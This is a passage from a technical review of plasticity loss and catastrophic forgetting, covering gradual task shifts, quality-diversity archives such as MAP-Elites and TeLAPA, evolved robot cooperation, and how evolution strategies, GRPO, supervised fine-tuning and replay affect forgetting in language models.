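Most of these experiments switch tasks instantly, and many use largely unrelated tasks. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, varied how abruptly the tasks changed. In one test, a small network had to memorize random labels for images of digits, and each new task randomly relabeled every image. With abrupt changes, accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

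In the gradual version, the probability assigned to each old label was slowly spread until all labels were equally likely, then shifted toward the new label. When Liu and Mou divided the transition into 50 steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. With two steps, the network did better than with an abrupt change, but its performance still declined. They got similar results by slowly mixing in examples from the new task, including with a small language model on artificial text.

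They explain this by treating the loss as a landscape in which training moves the weights toward the bottom of a valley. An abrupt change can leave the weights in a poor part of a new landscape, but if the change is small, they can follow the valley as it moves. Liu and Mou prove that gradient descent can keep following the valley through arbitrarily large changes if each change is divided into small enough steps. The proof assumes that each of these steps only slightly stretches or rotates the landscape, so the bottom of the valley stays equally low, but a real change of task could remove the valley altogether.

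There is also evidence that slow change can impair learning. Dohare and colleagues trained networks with only five hidden units to imitate a network with 100, while changing one part of the input at a time. Error eventually rose with all six common types of unit they tried, in some cases to the level of a linear network. Networks this small had to keep readjusting to fit even the current inputs, so a larger network might have coped better.

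Liu and Mou tested only supervised learning, where the experimenter controls how fast the task changes. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own progress changes its data and the rewards it has to predict. The walking robot lost plasticity even though its environment stayed the same, so a slowly changing environment would not necessarily prevent this loss.

### Predicting whether a network can still learn

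Since an agent's score also depends on exploration, Lyle and colleagues measure plasticity on a copy of the network. They train the copy for 2,000 steps to produce arbitrary outputs for inputs the agent has already seen, and compare its final error with that of a copy from the start of training. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that reports the share of the error that training removes:

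$$\frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

Predicting the result from the network's internal state would take less computation. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that effective rank can be a very poor predictor. In one of its examples, a network with 100 possible inputs has an effective rank of 98, close to the maximum. But the next task requires different answers for two inputs that the network represents identically, and the gradient is zero, so training makes no progress at any step size. A wide enough network with random weights would very probably remove almost all of the error in a single step.

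The example is artificial, but it shows that plasticity depends partly on what the network has to learn next. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses data from the new task. It combines the gradient's strength with its consistency across examples, and they prove that, under standard assumptions, it gives a lower bound on the progress made in one training step. In two supervised problems, it was more accurate than earlier measures at ranking saved copies of a network by their ability to learn. But because it needs examples from the new task, developers can't use it to predict whether a network will cope with a task that nobody has specified yet.

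### Whether the benchmarks overstate the problem

Liu and Mou suggest that current benchmarks may overstate how severe plasticity loss is in realistic conditions. They are probably right about agents that learn only a few related tasks. Earlier training helped Dohare's image network until it had learned 40 kinds of image, and Abbas's agent improved across the modes of Freeway. Dohare and colleagues also expect plasticity loss to matter less when a network learns only a few tasks, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

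Random labels are an especially harsh test because nothing the network learned for one task helps with the next. When Liu and Mou scrambled pixels instead, so that the network could reuse some of what it had learned, accuracy fell by only about 10% over 100 tasks. How well remedies worked also depended on the benchmark. L2 regularization did not help the small network on random labels, although it had helped in most of Dohare's experiments.

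The problem also occurs on standard tasks: the walking robot's performance collapsed on one because the researchers trained it for longer than usual. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* reports that making a network wider or deeper only delayed the loss of its ability to learn. Whether larger language models avoid this loss is still an open question, which *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studies using long streams of real text.

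Simulations could also understate the problem, because simulated robots usually get exact sensor readings. Bordne and Biedenkapp added noise to the readings in three control tasks. On the two harder ones, agents with periodic resets did better than agents without them, and overall their advantage grew with the noise. On easier tasks, noise sometimes helped preserve plasticity. In the hardest noisy settings, agents stopped improving mainly because their estimates of future reward grew out of control, often early in training, and not because they gradually lost plasticity.

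## Evolved robots and archives of diverse solutions

Most remedies for lost plasticity try to keep one network able to learn. Researchers who evolve robot controllers have more often faced search failure, where a population gets stuck on a mediocre behavior. Some now keep a large archive of different behaviors instead of looking for a single best one, and recent work applies the same idea to reinforcement-learning agents.

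### Premature convergence

Evolutionary computation searches for good designs or programs by mutation and selection. In each generation it scores the candidates, copies the better ones and makes random changes to the copies. Suppose it fills each place in the next generation by drawing two candidates at random and copying the better one. If the best genome makes up a share $p$ of the population, then its expected share in the next generation, ignoring mutation, is

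$$p' = 1 - (1-p)^2$$

At that rate, a single genome among 100 grows to about 72% of the population in seven generations and 99% in nine. From then on, almost every new candidate is a mutant of that genome, so the search covers little beyond its close variants. If none of those variants is better, progress stops. Researchers call it premature convergence when selection makes the population uniform before the search has found a better solution.

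Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, report that this tends to happen even when programmers raise the mutation rate or explicitly select for diversity. The problem is worst on "deceptive" tasks, where reaching a better solution requires passing through worse ones. Ostrowski's populations faced such a task when most steps that would have removed the useless AND function also lowered fitness.

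### When a better behavior needs a partner

A population can also get stuck on a behavior that is rewarded only because everyone shares it. Bernard, Bredeche and André (2020), in *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium*, simulated pairs of robots hunting prey that neither could catch alone. Each robot earned 125 points when the pair caught a boar and 250 when it caught a stag. For the first 3,000 generations stags were worth nothing, so all 30 populations evolved to hunt boars. The researchers then restored the reward for stags for another 6,000 generations, but with one boar and one stag in the arena, no population switched to hunting stags.

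The payoffs explain why. If a fraction $x$ of possible partners hunts stags and the rest hunt boars, a stag hunter can expect $250x$ points from a hunt and a boar hunter $125(1-x)$. Hunting stags pays better only when $x$ is above one third. Each population had 20 robots, so about seven would have had to switch to stags at the same time. A lone stag hunter scores less than the boar hunters, whereas in ordinary premature convergence a better solution would spread if mutation produced it.

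Mutation also hardly ever produced a stag hunter. Among 100,000 random mutants of a good boar hunter, Bernard and colleagues found 192 with more than a 1% chance of hunting the stag, and none that hunted only stags. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* describes an earlier comparison that suggests this rarity makes such traps much harder to escape. In a simple simulation where one gene determined whether an individual cooperated, every population escaped a similar trap, because cooperators could become common enough by chance. With the same parameters, simulated robots escaped in only 1 of 30 runs, because a robot needed several mutations to become a competent cooperator.

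The trap weakened when Bernard and colleagues made the hunt more complicated. With nine boars and nine stags in the arena, the partners had to agree on an individual animal as well as a species. In some populations, the robots evolved to circle each other as they moved, which kept each one in the other's view, and when one reached an animal the other soon joined it. Robots had evolved to follow a partner because it helped them catch boars, but this also let a mutant drawn to stags bring its partner along, and 12 of the 30 populations switched to stags.

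In another version, mutation could duplicate a robot's neural network, so the two partners could use different networks. All 30 populations evolved a leader and a follower, and 22 switched to stags. When networks could duplicate but both partners had to use the same one, 16 switched. With 30 runs in each group, the difference between 16 and 22 could easily be chance, so it is unclear how much the division of roles helped.

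### Specialists that evolved alone

Bernard's robots evolved in pairs and could adapt to each other. Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, evolved simulated robots one at a time and then put them to work in pairs. The robots had to carry objects from a source, across a four-meter slope, to a nest. A generalist carried each object all the way. Two specialists could instead split the work. A dropper released objects on the slope so that they slid into a storage area, and a collector took them from there to the nest.

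Each type evolved in three runs of 100 generations, with a population of 100. The specialists learned their own subtasks well, with the best droppers delivering 4 objects on average and the best collectors 4.7. But pairs of generalists outperformed pairs of specialists in five-minute tests with seven objects. A specialist's score on its own subtask also poorly predicted how well it would work in a team. Two collectors scored equally well alone, although one covered the storage area evenly and the other circled on one side of it. When each was paired with the best dropper, the first formed the best specialist team and the second formed the worst.

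A team of specialists can deliver no more than its weaker member allows, and it has to find and grasp every object twice. Robots that wandered out of their own area received sensor readings they had never encountered during evolution. The scoring probably also contributed, because a dropper got full credit for any object in the storage area, even one dropped where the collector would not find it.

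Leopardi and colleagues present this as a comparison under the same limited evaluation budget, but the budgets were equal only in the number of evaluations. Every controller had about 10,000 per run, each lasting four simulated minutes for a generalist and one for a specialist. A dropper and a collector together therefore had half the simulated time of one generalist, which may have held them back. Other studies have found that teams of different specialists outperform uniform teams. With only three runs of each type, the experiment is best read as an example in which the drawbacks of specialization outweighed its benefits.

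### How MAP-Elites keeps different solutions

In ordinary evolutionary computation, every candidate competes with every other. In MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mouret and Clune describe, candidates compete only with others of the same kind. The user chooses a performance score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features that describe each candidate, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid with one cell for every combination. The algorithm then takes these steps:

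1. Generate some random candidates, measure the score and features of each, and place it in the matching cell. If two belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Choose an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of the candidate in it.
3. Measure the copy's score and features.
4. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant. Otherwise discard it.
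5. Return to step 2, often millions of times.

A slow but unusual robot survives as long as no faster robot lands in its cell, and it is as likely as the fastest one to become a parent. Its mutated offspring may land in distant cells and outperform the robots already there, so a poor solution of one kind can lead to a good solution of another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches for one cell at a time.

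The grid guarantees variety only in the features the user chose. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that solutions spread widely across the grid are likely to have genomes concentrated in a small part of the possible range, because good solutions have much in common. They also note that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations.

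### Walking after losing a leg

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used such an archive to help a six-legged robot walk after damage. Its gait depended on 36 numbers. They described each gait by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. They ran MAP-Elites for 40 million rounds on a simulation of the undamaged robot, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer and produced an archive of about 13,000 gaits. In a separate comparison with 20 million simulated gaits per method, MAP-Elites filled 83% of the cells with gaits that averaged 0.22 meters per second, while random sampling filled 55% with gaits that averaged 0.06 meters per second.

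When the robot's speed drops, it starts to test gaits from the archive, with no diagnosis of what has broken. Each time it chooses the gait $x$ with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted speed, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that prediction and $\kappa$ is a small constant that encourages exploration. At first the predictions are simply the simulated speeds $P(x)$. After a test of one gait, $\chi$, they become roughly

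$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,\chi)\,\bigl[\text{measured speed} - P(\chi)\bigr]$$

where $k$ is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot tests a gait that reached 0.40 meters per second in simulation and measures only 0.10. Another gait with a simulated speed of 0.35 and a similarity of 0.5 then falls to 0.20, while very different gaits keep their predictions, so the robot will probably try one of those next. It stops when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

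| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (meters per second) | Gait found from the archive (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The physical robot completed 40 runs in each condition. In the four damaged conditions, it regained between 53% and 75% of its undamaged speed. It took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials, though one run in twenty took longer than 134 seconds. It reached the 20-trial limit without meeting the stopping rule in only 2 of the 240 runs across all six conditions.

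Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. They ran it 15 times with each of 14 kinds of damage. The arm succeeded in every run for 12 kinds of damage, and in 60% and 80% of runs for the other two, which required positions that the archive did not contain.

The archive contributed more to recovery than the method of searching it. In simulations of the robot with one leg removed, the full method reached a median of 0.26 meters per second after 17 trials, and choosing gaits from the archive at random still reached 0.21. The same kind of search without an archive, over the original 36 numbers, reached only 0.08 after 150 trials. If we treat that search as the fresh learner, savings were above 0.88. But that figure counts only trials on the damaged robot, not the 40 million simulated trials that came first.

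In later work, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016, *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*) had damaged robots recover while carrying on with a task. The robots regained most of their ability to move around an arena with obstacles, without anyone returning them to a starting position between trials.

### An archive for each task

Cully's archive was complete before the damage occurred, and no later training could overwrite it. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) introduces TeLAPA, a method that builds its archives while an agent learns one task after another. Lillo and Cheney tested it in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and earns a reward only by completing the task. The five tasks were to go to a named object, pick up a named object, unlock a door with a key, clear a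 blocked route to reach another object, and find a hidden key in a maze. The agent went through them in order, then through all five again.

On each task, TeLAPA trains one policy with the standard algorithm PPO. Starting from that policy, it makes 1,000 mutated policies and tests each for 50 episodes. It stores those that still perform well and behave differently enough from the policies in the archive, and adjusts the required difference to keep about 256 policies. A separate network measures the difference by turning recordings of each policy's behavior into eight numbers. This comparison replaces the fixed grid of MAP-Elites.

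When a new task begins, TeLAPA pools the archives of all earlier tasks, selects a few policies that behave differently from one another, and trains each briefly on the new task. Among the policies whose final success rates are close to the best, it favors those that improved quickly. It then starts full training from the stored version of the policy it chooses.

Lillo and Cheney compared TeLAPA with nine other methods over 20 runs. The table gives the average success rate on the second visit to each task for TeLAPA and three simpler methods.

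| Method | Go to object | Pick up object | Key and door | Blocked route | Maze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network each time | 0.26 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| One saved policy per task | 0.16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| One network trained throughout | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| TeLAPA | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

TeLAPA had the best average, but its advantage over the single network came from the three harder tasks. On the two easiest, the single network did better than TeLAPA, and Shrink and Perturb, applied between tasks, did better than both (0.74 and 0.93). On first visits, TeLAPA learned 50% of the tasks to the required standard, which was 90% of the best success rate that new networks typically reached. The next best method learned 41%.

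On revisits, TeLAPA needed an average of 3.35 million training steps to reach the standard, compared with 6.55 million for the single network and 7.75 million for a new network. TeLAPA therefore saved about 57% of the steps a new network needed, and the single network saved about 15%. Each average has a margin of error of more than 2 million steps, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

TeLAPA's archives mainly helped the agent recover from forgetting, but did not prevent it. By the end of the sequence, the agent's success on tasks it had learned had fallen by an average of 63%, while the method that saved one policy per task lost almost nothing.

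TeLAPA also led in other task orders. With the tasks in reverse order, its average success was 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the best single-network method, a larger lead than in the original order. In a scrambled order, its lead was about the same as in the original, at 0.93 to 0.81. In a longer sequence of eight tasks, each visited twice, it led Shrink and Perturb by only 0.69 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error.

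The results changed more when all the methods received a small bonus during training for visiting unfamiliar states. Shrink and Perturb then averaged 0.72 and TeLAPA 0.68. Another single-network method, with a different type of unit, rose from 0.39 to 0.71. Some of TeLAPA's original advantage therefore probably came from avoiding search failure in tasks where rewards are rare, rather than from preserving plasticity.

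### The best old policy and the best starting point

Saving only the best policy for each task can discard a better starting point for a later one. Lillo and Cheney took pairs of an old task and a new one and examined every stored policy that was nearly as good as the best on the old task. In 35.5% of pairs, at least one of these alternatives outperformed the old task's best policy after brief training on the new task.

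So an agent that kept only its best old policy would have lost a better starting point in about a third of cases. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the comparison takes the highest of several noisy scores, and a policy will sometimes score highest by luck.

On the new task, some policies that behaved much like the best one did better and some did worse, with differences centered near zero. Picking an alternative at random would therefore bring little benefit, so the agent has to try several. It couldn't have used scores on the old task to find the right one, since they measure only how well a policy does that task. Similarly, among Kumawat's digital organisms, genomes equally well adapted to one environment could have very different numbers of mutants useful in another.

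Adding variety alone did not help. When TeLAPA drew 10% of the parents for new policies from other tasks' archives, average success fell from 0.71 to 0.64, although the margins of error overlap.

### What an archive costs

Building and searching the archives took about 86 million extra steps in the environment over the ten task visits, or 8.6 million per visit. That is more than the 7.75 million steps a new network needed to reach the standard. The savings of 0.57 exclude these extra steps, and TeLAPA would have no savings if we counted them. The method makes more sense when practice is much easier before a change than after it, as it was for Cully's robot.

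The extra steps were quick to simulate, so a full run took 20 hours, only five more than with the single network. Peak memory was about five times higher, at 53 gigabytes. The archives and related data took up 140 megabytes, compared with 3 for one saved policy per task. These policies are very small, but 256 full copies of the three-billion-parameter language model that Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned would take up about 1.5 terabytes per task at two bytes per weight.

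An archive also depends on how its designers describe behavior. Cully's robot arm sometimes failed because its archive recorded only the gripper's final position, so it lacked other ways of moving that the damage required. The six-legged robot was less sensitive to this choice, and did about as well in simulation when the researchers picked six features at random from a list of 63. TeLAPA learns its own descriptions, but the network that produces them changes with each task, so it recomputes the outdated ones from saved recordings. A version that froze the network and skipped this step averaged only 0.51 on revisits in the original task order, but did almost as well as the full method in the reversed and scrambled orders.

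TeLAPA also had an advantage in its tests, because the agent knew when each task began. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) points this out and proposes an archive that grows while the environment changes and finds stored specialists by the physics the agent detects. Because TeLAPA stores complete sets of weights, it can reuse a policy only on tasks with the same inputs and actions.

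Outside MiniGrid, Lillo and Cheney tested TeLAPA on three simulated walking or running robots. Each robot encountered five levels of friction twice. TeLAPA retained earlier skills better than the simpler methods, but on two of the robots, a single network trained throughout scored higher on average than TeLAPA (0.38 compared with 0.32, and 0.88 compared with 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1). On the third, TeLAPA's lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Lillo and Cheney did not tune TeLAPA for these robots, so it might do better with other settings.

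## Language models fine-tuned on one task

Keeping archives of whole policies is impractical for large language models, so to teach a model a new task, developers usually keep training the same weights that hold its other abilities. The training method strongly affects how many of those abilities the model keeps, even among methods that teach the new task about equally well.

### One arithmetic game, two training methods

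Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with evolution strategies (ES), a method that never computes a gradient. At each step, ES makes $N$ copies of the model and adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to all the weights of copy $i$. The copies answer the training questions, and ES converts each copy's reward into a z-score $z_i$, the number of standard deviations by which it beat or missed the average. It then moves the original weights toward the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly:

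$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. ES needs much less memory than gradient training, which makes it attractive for models that would keep learning after release.

With 200 training examples, accuracy on Countdown peaked at 53.0% under ES and 56.4% under GRPO. To measure forgetting, Abdi and colleagues tested successive versions of the model on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday passages continue. HellaSwag accuracy held steady under GRPO, but under ES it ended about 10% below its peak. It kept falling after step 200 under ES, even though Countdown accuracy had almost stopped improving by then.

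They attribute the forgetting to how much the weights changed and how many of them changed. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, measured by the norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). About 95% of the weights had moved by less than one millionth under GRPO, whereas ES had changed most of them. Large changes to most of the weights would probably disturb other abilities that depend on them.

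This evidence comes from one small model, one earlier ability and a population of 30 copies. Unlike ES, GRPO also had a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The experiment shows only that large, dense changes and forgetting occurred together.

The part of the explanation about how many weights change looks weak. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning seemed to leave most weights unchanged because the models were trained in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In that format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so smaller updates can disappear. When they trained in a more precise format, the models performed identically, but most weights no longer appeared unchanged. The 95% figure may therefore be partly a rounding effect.

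### A random walk through the weights

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) better explain why ES moves the weights so far in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions, one after another. ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO.

They argue that the reward depends on only a tiny share of the directions in which the weights can move. In all the other directions, a copy's score has nothing to do with its noise, so the update is random. Over $T$ steps these random updates add up to a random walk, whose expected squared length is

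$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$, $d$ about 4 billion), the formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00. Almost all of the movement therefore had nothing to do with the tasks.

The random walk also explains why Abdi's model kept getting worse after it had learned Countdown. ES converts the rewards to z-scores at every step, so they have the same spread even when the copies differ only by luck. As a result, the random part of the update does not shrink when there is nothing left to learn. In GRPO, by contrast, a group of equally good answers produces no update from the reward.

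This resembles mutation accumulation in evolving populations. The formula suggests two ways to slow it. Quadrupling the population halves the distance, although matching GRPO's distance this way would take more than 200,000 copies per step. The other way, training for fewer steps, takes less compute. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model with ES for 300 steps per task instead of 100, it learned each task better (76.5% compared with 68.1% in chemistry) but lost much more of its ability on earlier tasks.

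For Abdi's settings, the formula predicts a distance of about 80, similar to Hoy's first measurement. If this prediction is right, the gap was a thousandfold in one study and a hundredfold in the other mostly because Abdi's GRPO runs moved less.

How far fine-tuning moves a model's weights is, on its own, a poor predictor of how much ability the model loses. Hoy and colleagues moved models set distances along the direction each training method had taken. Over the same distance, GRPO's direction harmed general abilities more than ES's, which did about as much harm as a random direction. Models trained with GRPO forget little because their weights hardly move, while ES moves the weights so far that even mostly harmless changes can add up.

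### Does ES always forget?

Hoy and colleagues found milder forgetting than Abdi's team did. After all four tasks, with 100 ES steps on each, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. They had switched off GRPO's penalty on drift, so the penalty can't have prevented forgetting.

The ranking reversed on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. ES raised the score from 79.7% to 81.9%, and GRPO lowered it to 78.4%. A single test such as HellaSwag can therefore be misleading about which method forgets more. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting also affects multilingual skills and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

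Hoy and colleagues describe 100-step ES as comparatively stable, but over three runs, average accuracy on Countdown fell from 74.5% just after training on it to 64.9% after training on the other three tasks. The final figure varied widely between runs. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO. *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) also reports severe forgetting when ES trains simulated robots on one movement task after another.

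Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that ES necessarily causes forgetting. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a fourth on harder maths. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. But the three GSM8K models' average accuracy on five tests outside the training task changed by only +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points under ES, and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 under GRPO. Ba and colleagues conclude that ES preserves other abilities better than GRPO, but they base this on scores that allow up to 32 attempts per question, which are also higher when a model's answers are more varied. With one attempt per question, GRPO scored slightly higher than ES for all three models.

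Ba and colleagues also reset the smallest weight changes to zero. They could undo most of the changes with little effect on the trained task, as expected if most of the movement was a random walk. These models had mostly kept their other abilities, so it is unclear whether the same method would repair a model that had lost them.

They think Abdi's model forgot because it overfitted its small training set. One of their models was also Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so the difference must lie in the training or the tests. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with GRPO on the same 200 examples kept its HellaSwag score. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task in their single-task runs and saw no overfitting.

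The number of steps is another plausible cause. Hoy compared 100 and 300 steps and found that longer training makes forgetting worse, but more steps on the same examples also make overfitting more likely. Training on small and large sets for the same number of steps would help separate the effect of step count from that of overfitting. For now, ES seems more likely than GRPO to cause forgetting, especially in long runs, but shorter or better-chosen training can probably avoid most of it.

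### Learning from supplied answers or from one's own

Supervised fine-tuning is much more common than ES, and it can cause much worse forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* compares it with GRPO on three training tasks. The answers for supervised fine-tuning came from a larger model, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. "Gain" is the improvement on the training task in percentage points, and "drop" is the average fall on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests.

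| Model | Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
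| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A lower learning rate, meaning smaller training steps, reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning. But the models then performed worse on the new task than those trained at a higher rate, even with five times as many passes through the data.

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, which the researchers tested separately. Removing GRPO's penalty on drift made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning method that does not compare answers within a group, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot roughly as little on two of the three tasks. In both methods, the model learns from answers it has just produced.

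Shenfeld and colleagues also concluded that reinforcement learning protects old skills because the model trains on its own answers. They tested whether learning from wrong answers could explain the effect instead. A model trained on right and wrong answers from other models forgot about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning, while a model trained only on its own right answers forgot as little as one trained with GRPO.

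Evolution strategies (ES) can make a model forget a great deal, even though the method also uses answers that slightly altered copies of the current model have just produced. Fresh answers protect a model from forgetting only if the training method does not add large random changes to the model.

### KL divergence and forgetting

Both papers explain the difference using KL divergence, whose formula is

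$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose the original model gives two correct answers with equal probability, and the fine-tuned model gives one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The divergence is about 0.51 with the original model as $P$ and about 0.37 with the fine-tuned model as $P$. The order matters because the divergence is large mainly when $Q$ gives a low probability to something that $P$ does often.

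In supervised fine-tuning, $P$ is the source of the answers and $Q$ is the model, so the model has to spread its probability over every kind of answer supplied. Reinforcement learning corresponds to the reverse order, so the model can settle on some good answers and ignore others.

*Retaining by Doing* illustrates the consequences with a simple simulation, in which the model is a probability curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training stretched the curve to cover the new target and drew probability away from the old hump. Reinforcement learning moved the second hump to the target and left the first largely intact. When the curve had only one hump, supervised training caused slightly less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was farther away.

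Shenfeld and colleagues propose a law relating forgetting to this KL divergence, measured on the new task. In their small image experiment, no measure of weight change accounted for more than 58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL divergence did. They then found the set of perfectly accurate labels closest to the original model's answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on the answers a model ends up giving than on whether it learned them by imitation or reward.

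In *Retaining by Doing*, models forgot badly when they were trained to imitate their own correct answers. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after it trained on general knowledge this way, compared with 28.9 when it imitated a larger model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that are always correct, the original model's own correct answers are the closest to it in KL divergence. But the trained Llama model's KL divergence from the original was large, so it had not ended up near the distribution that generated its training data. Training on a few sampled answers per question with a high learning rate may have moved it much further from the original model than that distribution is.

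The Qwen models tested showed little or no forgetting when fresh answers were collected at the start of each pass through the data. Their accuracy was similar to or higher than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This method takes less computation than full reinforcement learning, which generates new answers at every step.

The law does not predict forgetting well across different tasks. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 34.9 and a drop of only 0.9 points on other tasks. Training the model to imitate its own answers on general knowledge produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14 points. The law may still be useful for comparing ways to learn the same task.

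Measuring divergence only on the new task can also miss changes elsewhere. After Hoy's model learned Countdown, its answers on that task had diverged by 0.21 under ES and 0.38 under GRPO. Later training on mathematics shifted its chemistry answers by 0.62 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO, although the size of such shifts varied greatly between runs. Abdi and colleagues found that HellaSwag accuracy fell as divergence rose under ES, but found no such link under GRPO. They concluded that KL divergence was a less reliable sign of forgetting when comparing the two methods.

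### Mixing in earlier data

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes data from earlier training into the new training data. An update that ruins an old skill then raises the loss.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on twelve kinds of text. They measured forgetting by the loss on the general text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. As a rule of thumb, they report that making 1% of the fine-tuning data pretraining text is enough to prevent forgetting, with little effect on the new task. Their formula for the loss after fine-tuning is

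$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)\,N\bigr)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $L_0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the amount of new data, $N$ here the number of weights and $p$ the share of replay. The other symbols are constants fitted to each kind of text.

According to this formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger. For mathematics problems, $B$ is 9,135 and $\alpha$ is 0.74, so 1% replay is equivalent to a model about 92 times larger and cuts the middle term about 28-fold. For Wikipedia articles, 1% replay only halves that term. This difference makes sense because Wikipedia is closer to the pretraining text, so training on it disturbs the model less.

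Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that without replay, small models would have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data to do as well. In models with 8 billion weights, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. It helped most when the original training contained little of the new material.

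Developers often lack a language model's original training data, but the model can generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote passages like those in its original training data, including a medical abstract and some Python code. They then taught the model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalizing the KL divergence between the original and current models on the generated text. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

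This penalty applies to general text, unlike GRPO's usual one, so it protects old behavior more directly. It worked equally well on text from another model's training data. But when Marek and colleagues trained the model to predict that text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that training on the text forced the model to learn another distribution, while the penalty only required its predictions to stay the same.

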